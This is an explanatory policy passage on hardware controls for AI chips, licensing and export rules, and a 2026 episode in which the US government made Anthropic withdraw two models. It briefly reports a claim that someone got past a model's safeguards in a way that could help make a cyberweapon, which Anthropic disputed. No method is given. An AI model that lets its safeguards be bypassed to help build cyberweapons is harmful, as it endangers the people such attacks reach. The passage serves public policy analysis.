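Vipra objects to hardware controls even if engineers can make them secure and private. All the most advanced AI chips depend on American technology, so the United States could require the controls as a condition of export on its own. Other countries would have no way to check that it wasn't making unrestricted chips for itself or keeping a backdoor. Vipra also expects the controls to spread beyond their original purpose, as happened with facial recognition, which police adopted to find missing children and then used for mass surveillance.

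Petrie and colleagues reply by pointing to flexHEG's open design and shared control, and they want clear legal limits on the rules governments may impose. They argue that a determined government could already restrict chip sales to licensed cloud companies and make those companies monitor their customers. But they acknowledge that hardware controls could make surveillance more efficient, which is much of Vipra's concern.

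*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends Plan A by comparing its rules to those for controlled medicines. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, yet most people hardly notice. The comparison also shows how authorized users can be denied access in practice. The author says that patients often miss prescriptions when something goes wrong and sometimes face crippling shortages.

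Vipra and the CAIS Action Fund both worry that American policy will push other countries away from American chips, but they blame different policies. Vipra thinks hardware controls would give China and others more reason to develop their own chips. The CAIS Action Fund thinks the greater danger is broad export bans, which the United States could relax if it could track chips. A country that can't otherwise buy American chips may accept a location check. It would have more reason to refuse a chip that Washington could disable, especially for use in hospitals or defense.

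### Denial without special hardware

In June 2026 the US government cut off lawful users of two AI models without using a lock on any chip. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality.

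The government didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export license requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Users lost access before outsiders could judge who was right.

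On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. The European Union had lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it. CEPA, a policy research center, noted that an order meant to prevent cyberattacks had also hurt people who defend against such attacks.

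The order worked so quickly because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. The company had kept the weights to itself, so it could stop everyone from using them, and the government needed to give an order to only one company. The government couldn't have withdrawn copies of the weights from customers' own machines in the same way. It also has no comparable way to switch off chips that customers already own, though operating licenses would give it one.

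The length of the licenses would affect how much harm such an order did. Fable's users lost access for about 19 days. If an issuer refused all renewals for 19 days, the share of lawful chips that stopped would be

19 ÷ 30 ≈ 63%

with 30-day licenses that owners renewed at the last moment, but only 21% with 90-day licenses. If owners topped up their 30-day licenses whenever they had 15 days left, about 27% would stop. Longer licenses therefore give lawful owners more time to challenge a refusal.

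The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but warns that officials could favor political allies or companies the president's family had invested in. It recommends that any restriction require disclosure and judicial review, and possibly give Congress a way to overturn it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration still hadn't published its framework for frontier models, leaving it unclear which models were covered.

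The same safeguards could apply to chip licenses. A law could require the issuer to explain a refusal and to keep renewing the license during a court appeal, unless the owner had reported the chips stolen. A smuggler posing as a lawful buyer could also appeal, so the court would have to decide quickly.
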